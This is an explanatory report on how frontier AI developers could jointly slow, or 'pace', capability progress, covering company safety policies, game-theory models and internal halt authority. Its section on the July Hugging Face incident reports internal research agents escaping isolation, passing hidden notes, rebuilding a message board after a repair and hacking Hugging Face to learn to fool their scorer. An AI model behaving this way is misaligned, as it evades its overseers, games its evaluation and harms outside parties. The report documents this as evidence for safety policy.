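# How AI companies could prepare to slow frontier development together

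## What pacing means and how it reached the AI companies' agenda

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping work on them. It concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Many industry leaders disagreed with a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but in the summer of 2026 several of them came to support a version of the idea. That July, over a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking for the means to slow development. They wrote that competition kept each company from slowing down alone, and that the tools for doing it together did not yet exist. On one Saturday in September, the heads of rival firms publicly agreed that frontier development needed pacing.

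### Pacing, pauses, moratoria and delayed releases

Pacing has been defined in at least two ways. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AIs above a specified capability level. For example, delaying a model of a given ability from March to December would count as pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align their models (to make them pursue what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming it. He adds that pacing does not mean halting training.

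A company could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If alignment research went well, it could satisfy Amodei's without delaying any model. It could also keep to a slow timetable and do nothing useful with the extra time. Amodei partly addresses this by writing, in the same essay, that the rate of capability improvement has to fall and that companies must use the time wisely. Anyone drafting a commitment would still have to decide which of the two an inspector should check.

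A pause is a complete stop to a named activity, such as one training run or one release, for a limited time, and it can be one tool for pacing. The simplest option the AI Futures Project sets out is a temporary pause on all improvement of frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The group regards this as a stopgap until rules that let training resume are ready. Its next option lets training continue slowly. A company would have to use perhaps 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving about 5 percent for making models more capable.

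A moratorium is a prohibition with no end date that lapses only when its conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, drafted the best-known example in October 2025. Its letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories. The proposed ban applied to a type of system, regardless of how fast developers were approaching it.

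People often confuse pacing with delaying a release, which is a much smaller step. In the summer of 2026, US officials forced OpenAI to hold back the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Such a delay changes when customers get a model, but not necessarily how fast the company's researchers build the next one. The newsletter mtslive makes this point about coordination between US companies in general in *America First*.

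### The stages a company can slow

Work on a frontier model has four stages, and a company can slow any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text and code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at writing software and completing long tasks comes from this stage. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work. This may happen long before the final stage, public release, or the model may never be released. Testing continues throughout, and OpenAI's technical report on its July security incident has separate plans for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, and for evaluation and auditing.

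Companies can slow development differently at each stage. They can start a pretraining run later or make it smaller. They can hold back reinforcement learning while they repair the tasks and the scoring, and OpenAI delayed such runs after the incident. For internal deployment, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The public would then probably get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research.

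Recursive self-improvement matters so much to the argument because what happens in the third stage determines whether slowing the last stage is enough. The term means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In its strong sense, it refers to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research and policy arm, used this sense in an essay that the legal writer Felstead (2026) discussed in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Anthropic said that nobody had reached that point. In September, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, but he meant the weak sense, in which AI does a growing part of the work of making the next generation. The two statements are consistent, though people reading them in the press could easily think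 otherwise.

The evidence for the weak sense comes mostly from the companies. Nolan cites research from June in which Anthropic reported that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. That share is a poor guide to the speed of development, since people may still decide what to build and wait for the same experiments to finish.

Even so, the prospect changes when safeguards are needed. Testing before release makes sense when the danger lies in what customers might do with a model, but it would come too late if models do the research. The gains would then build up inside the company, in systems that outsiders may never see, and each system would shorten the wait for the next. A capable but misaligned model doing this research could also sabotage it or train its successor to share its own aims, which the AI Futures Project gives as a reason to limit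 which models do the work.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

The argument about internal models was fairly abstract until July, when a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problem began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store and reach the internet through it, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart and offline. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The staff who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the store, and testing resumed.

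By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks pooled their discoveries, and between 11 and 13 July they broke deep into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. Its investigators linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July.

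Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' logs at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives their figures: about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found instead that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer OpenAI was actually using did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

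The attack matters to the debate on pacing because the model that led it was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no test at the point of release would have stopped it. The model was running with reduced safeguards because the company wanted to measure the most it could do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, played a smaller part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that safeguards had to stay ahead of capability, "including pacing capabilities when needed". The incident is certainly a case for stronger security and better detection at one company. The case for pacing also needs the premise that security will keep falling behind at the present speed of development.

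### The statement of 28 July

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them, and that society might need the option to buy time. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

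The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Nor did they name a trigger (the event or measurement that would start a slowdown) or a limit (a value that developers would commit not to exceed until they had met some condition). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought these omissions made the text work, because people who agreed only on preparing could sign it.

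The comments support his view. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was among those who signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

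The list had 1,171 names at one point and soon passed 1,200. One count from the evening of 28 July, reproduced by thezvi, found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google (1.9 percent), based on LinkedIn staff numbers. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the prevailing view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single company could risk going first.

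### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement and wrote that the slowing should begin, because of AI's growing part in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not show how he arrived at that timeframe. He wrote that he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. Current models give them plenty to study, and he thought that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

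His plan had three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
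2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

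*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies, which came the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls, posted "Dario is right" after an hour. Ninety minutes later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, he linked the plan to his company's call for an industry standards body.

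Only Altman attached a promise, that OpenAI too would take in evaluators with employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* includes a further post from 13 September, in which he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The day produced four endorsements and two commitments, both to the first step. Berkowitz was right to wonder whether the four men meant the same thing by "slow".

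### The objections

Critics attacked the plan on several grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that shut out competitors. A post on Anthropic's behalf, archived by The Code, answers that the company would rather restrain only the very best models and not those catching up. Such a rule would shrink the leaders' advantage, but so far it is only a preference.

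The objection about China is harder to answer, and Amodei concedes much of it. He says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. The AI Futures Project replies that slower US companies would leave Chinese ones with less to copy or steal. That may well be true, but mtslive, which makes a similar argument about open models, admits that its argument is speculative and has little data behind it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government showed interest in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development.

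Others found all of this too mild. In a critique of the July statement that thezvi reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would stand, somebody would close it immediately. His complaint also has some force against the September essay, which warns of losing the internet within a year but proposes only one immediate step, letting observers in.

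### What a company would have to build

Sacks also dared the companies, if they were serious, to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. To do that, a company would need several things in place in advance, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. People inside the company with the authority to order a slowdown, and to hold to it while it costs money.
2. A measure of progress that rivals also accept, with a trigger and a limit, so that those people have something to act on.
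3. Stopping points, the stages in training and release that work may not pass without a recorded decision. Without them a limit is only a number.
4. Outside evaluators with enough access to see whether the company really stopped, since competitors will not take its word.
5. A written agreement between the companies on who slows down, when, and what happens if one of them cheats.
6. Clearance under competition law, which Felstead warns might forbid rivals to agree on a pause at all.
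7. Governments that can bind the developers who never signed, in China and elsewhere.

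## Why companies make a slowdown depend on their rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written safety rules that make each company's obligations depend partly on how its competitors behave. Sacks, by contrast, assumed in his dare that a company could slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause depended much less on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk dating from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside review, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. But version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, let the company make up for missing safeguards with interim measures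 that brought the risk down to an acceptable level. A footnote added that if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Version 3.4, of 8 July, argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

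Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that arrives as the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
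- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that case. The standard of proof also favours continuing development, because Anthropic must have clear or strong evidence about its rivals before either commitment applies, and it expects that it will often lack this information.

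Anthropic may then defend going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it makes this argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. Anthropic (2026) explained in its notes on an April revision that it also remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate, but competitors cannot rely on this as they could on a promise to pause.

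OpenAI's rule concerns safeguards rather than pauses. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is its policy on severe risks, and announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

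The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the condition most easily when the danger was already high. OpenAI's clause can also only relax the company's standards, whereas Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors can lead it to raise its own.

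In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise also depends on a rival, but here the rival's progress would lead OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI would have to accept that the other project was both closer and safe, which is a lot to ask of a competitor.

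### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two companies agree to slow down, and each decides every month whether to keep the agreement. The table shows one company's monthly payoff, in invented units.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
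| **Company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 5 | 1 |

A company that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So in any single month both companies race and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

Repetition can change this, because a company that cheats one month can lose its partner's cooperation in later months. Suppose each company slows until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races in every later month. T is the payoff from racing while the other slows (5), R is the payoff when both slow (3), and P is the payoff when both race (1). δ is the weight a company gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now.

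A company that keeps the agreement gets R every month, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats and its rival takes k months to notice, it gets T for k months and P from then on, worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k,

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the rival has to catch cheating within six months to deter it. Honest behaviour is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if the rival notices after six months and 30.9 if it notices after seven.

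The six-month limit depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 5, perhaps because AI had begun to speed up research, the rival would have only two months to detect cheating. The weight companies place on the future, δ, matters just as much. At δ = 0.99 they could tolerate more than five years of undetected cheating, but at 0.8 only three months. Ordinary interest rates would put the monthly δ above 0.99, so 0.9 describes a company that thinks the race may end soon and later payoffs may never come. Several of the people calling for a slowdown believe roughly that, which makes the agreement they want harder to keep.

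A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the cheater loses its advantage when its rival finds out. Both companies then race, each gets 1, and the head start counts for nothing. If the cheater instead keeps a lead worth L a month, L replaces P in the formula. If L is 2, the rival has three months to notice. If L is 3 or more, no detection is fast enough to deter cheating, because the cheater gets 5 until it is caught and at least as much afterwards as it would have had by staying honest. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a lead if a company a few months ahead used its better models to move further ahead.

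### When shared danger makes pacing hold

The table also leaves out the reason for slowing, which is that a disaster would hurt both companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this in its model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g, slower than full speed.

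There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits, which is the only reason the firms care about it. The risk stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

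What happens depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing for good from a level start. Either firm can secure at least the payoff of a joint race simply by racing, and with so little danger that payoff beats pacing.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
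- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but a race in which both always go at full speed is not. A leader would gain by slowing for a short time even against a rival that never slowed.

An agreement could make the most difference in the intermediate range. In one example (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the two cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe and are better off than in a race. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start again without its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the firm race. The danger and the profits are the same in both cases, so the firm's choice depends only on how it expects its rival to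 respond.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. Starting late makes it harder. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so it prefers to keep racing. Models that are already too capable also keep creating risk during a pause. If companies wait until the danger is obvious before agreeing to slow down, they could therefore find that neither still wants to.

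The model also includes a version of the detection problem, in which a firm can hide a new AI model for a time L before deploying it. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a permanent lead of L(1 − g). With g at 0.5, six hidden months give a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In the intermediate range, if the hazard also never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing survives only when L is below a critical length. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

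A permanent lead does not always ruin an agreement in this game, because a company that cheats must weigh its gain against the risk of losing everything in the race that follows. In the simpler game, a permanent lead always ruined the agreement once it was worth 3 a month. Outside evaluators who could see internal models would shorten the time a company could cheat undetected, so pacing would hold under a wider range of conditions.

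All of this requires the two firms to know how dangerous racing is and where the safety threshold lies. Real companies disagree about both. A company that thinks the danger is low, rightly or wrongly, has no reason to keep an agreement. Its rivals also have to guess what it thinks.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons companies race. In his model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for capability research throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

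The companies also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee a win. Gan took his starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. He presents them as a scenario, not as an estimate of the real risk.

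| Who sets the pace | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same companies, with a prize that ignores arrival dates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

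Removing the contest to be first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove. But Gan shows that the contest's share depends on the order in which two causes are removed. The second cause is that each company ignores two-thirds of the danger its own speed adds, because that part falls on the other two companies. If companies first had to count all of that danger, the chance of catastrophe would drop to 33 percent with the contest still running, and the contest would account for only 39 percent of the 69-point reduction. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

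These shares depend on how strong Gan assumed the contest to be. He chose a strength at which racing companies would pick 50 percent, so the model is not evidence that the real contest is that strong. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no contest, however strong, produces the 50 percent figure, because companies would exceed it even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these unconditional estimates, but many people in the industry could reasonably put it below the 11.8 percent threshold, where his main result does not hold.

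Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies in the race, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four. He finds that companies could reach the common pace without any rule on speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added. But he points out that real publications are late and incomplete, and that foreign competitors can read them too.

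Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a pledge can sometimes hold. The results differ mainly because Gan's companies choose their research share once and keep it, so nobody can punish a company that breaks its word, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies watch each other and respond. Gan's result is therefore a good reason to doubt pledges that nobody can enforce, but it is less relevant to an agreement under which the other companies would notice cheating and speed up in reply.

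### Whether a leader can slow alone

If a leader could slow down alone without losing much, or if its example persuaded the others, companies would need much less preparation. Anthropic provided a partial test on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. News reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Delaying pretraining is a larger step than holding back a release.

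Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company's newly listed shares rose 8 percent to 99 dollars. One day's share price is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, and buyers may have expected it to be short.

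Amodei called six weeks substantial, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Gan's formula for the contest gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would reduce a company's chance of winning. A company level with two rivals has a one-in-three chance, which would fall to about 31 percent if it arrived six weeks late. If it cut its research to the level of Gan's common rule while its rivals kept racing, it would arrive about four years after them, with a chance of about 1 percent. A leading company could probably accept the six-week delay, but hardly the four-year one.

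Anthropic has made other sacrifices on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, includes Amodei's reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China, among other steps. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive. Calvin's own list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and the end of Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause. Both lists seem fair. Anthropic has given up sales and time, but it has kept buying the computing power to stay ahead.

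OpenAI has also paused model training on its own. According to Axios, Altman said the July breach forced the company to do so. That pause fits Gan's account quite well. A company has a strong reason to stop when its own systems are out of control, but a much weaker one when most of the danger falls on others.

There is better evidence that one company's example can spread rules and procedures. Safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators within hours of its announcement. But these steps barely reduce a company's lead. Anthropic's promise to pause put much more of its lead at risk, and the company dropped the promise after two and a half years because it could not count on others to do the same.

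In Gan's model, rivals would only partly match a slowdown. If one of three companies cut its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the others would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut to 10 percent would bring the others down only to 46 percent, and a very small cut would hardly move them. An 18-point reduction is a lot for one company to achieve, but that company would give up almost any hope of the prize, while its rivals shared the benefit of the lower risk.

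Fudenberg and Koh's model supports slowing alone more, since a leader in sufficient danger gains by slowing briefly whatever its rival does. Anthropic's delay is too recent to show which model is more accurate. According to HuffPost Greece, the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension while its rivals kept training would be a much harder test of its willingness to slow alone than the first six weeks were.

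## Deciding who inside a company can order a slowdown

Amodei announced Anthropic's November delay himself, so nobody at the company had to overrule him. A chief executive who wants to slow down can usually give the order. Slowing down is harder when an engineer or a safety team sees a reason to stop and the chief executive wants to continue. Whether work then stops depends on who else has the authority to stop it, how fast they can use it, and whether staff and investors go along with them.

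### From the alarm to the restart

A slowdown can begin only once a warning reaches somebody who understands it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but the company did not understand what it meant until July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should record this kind of delay. To shorten the delay, a company could have anyone who sees a trigger report it in writing to an officer on duty, with a copy to someone outside the project so that a manager whose project is under suspicion could not hold the report back.

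The company must then decide how many people must agree before work stops. Suppose three officers review every alarm separately. Each recognises a real danger 70 percent of the time and mistakes a harmless event for a danger 10 percent of the time. These invented figures show how much the voting rule matters.

| Who must agree to stop | Real dangers stopped | Harmless work stopped |
|---|---|---|
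| Any one officer | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

A company can combine the first two rules. Any one officer could halt work for 48 hours, and two of the three would have to confirm a longer stop. Most false alarms would then stop work for two days. About 19 in 100 real dangers would still trigger the first halt but not get the two votes needed to extend it, unless the officers used the two days to gather more evidence. To do that, they would need the logs and people to read them. If the officers cannot agree in time, a halt that lasts until somebody lifts it is safer than one that expires by itself.

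Extra officers help less than the table suggests, because colleagues who read the same reports and own shares in the same company tend to miss the same things.

Below the board, the chief executive has usually had the power to overrule a halt. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of staff advises on safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he names makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took that post in October 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his holding at about 242 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the price Anthropic set for its listing. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, but a company that wants an independent second opinion should still choose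 someone with a smaller financial stake.

Someone other than the head of the halted project should authorise the restart, because the head has the strongest motive to believe the problem is fixed. The decision should also depend on what has changed since the halt. If staff rebuild a faulty system without learning why it failed, as OpenAI's staff did in early July, the same agents may get around the repair.

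Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company write a record before it acts, listing who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. Staff would add the outcome later. The record would name any manager who overrode a warning, but the names of those who objected would stay confidential. The proposal also covers earlier decisions, such as which incidents to class as minor, because the company has already made most of the important choices by the time of a release.

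### Who holds power at each company

The five companies differ most in what could happen if the chief executive refused to slow down.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop work against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can decide the other three | The board |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The board, and for releases the Foundation's safety committee |
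| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where two founders have long held about half the votes | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes | Nobody, if he holds firm |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, but Elon Musk has most of the power | Probably nobody |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but they cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The board selects and oversees the chief executive, according to Anthropic's own account of the trust. Trustees who wanted a slowdown would therefore have to persuade the directors or replace them. That could settle a long policy dispute, but it would be far too slow for an attack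 like July's, which lasted three days.

The founders have separate power through Founder LLC, a company they own together. It holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes. Amodei can give daily orders as chief executive, but he cannot control shareholder votes alone.

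The trust's independence has been in doubt for some time. In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's October prospectus, concluded that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders have a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. If he is right, the trust is well protected from outside investors but much less so from the founders and employees, whose work it might try to stop.

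The founders' control can also end. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, and their special share disappears when the transition ends. The trust would then no longer face a founder majority, but the process would take at least 540 days, or about 18 months.

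Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The White House Accord of September calls for a board committee too. Such a committee can halt a training run only if the board gives it that power in writing.

OpenAI's main safeguard comes from an agreement it made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, which is a clearer power than Anthropic's trust has. But OpenAI never planned to release the main model behind the July attack, so the committee would have had to rely on its more general power to require safety measures.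 The agreement also may not last. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed in June said that if the structure made a stock market listing difficult, they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement.

At Meta and SpaceX, one man can order a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and SpaceX's June listing concentrated power in him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held their votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, without running it day to day. They could probably replace the directors, but only by voting together.

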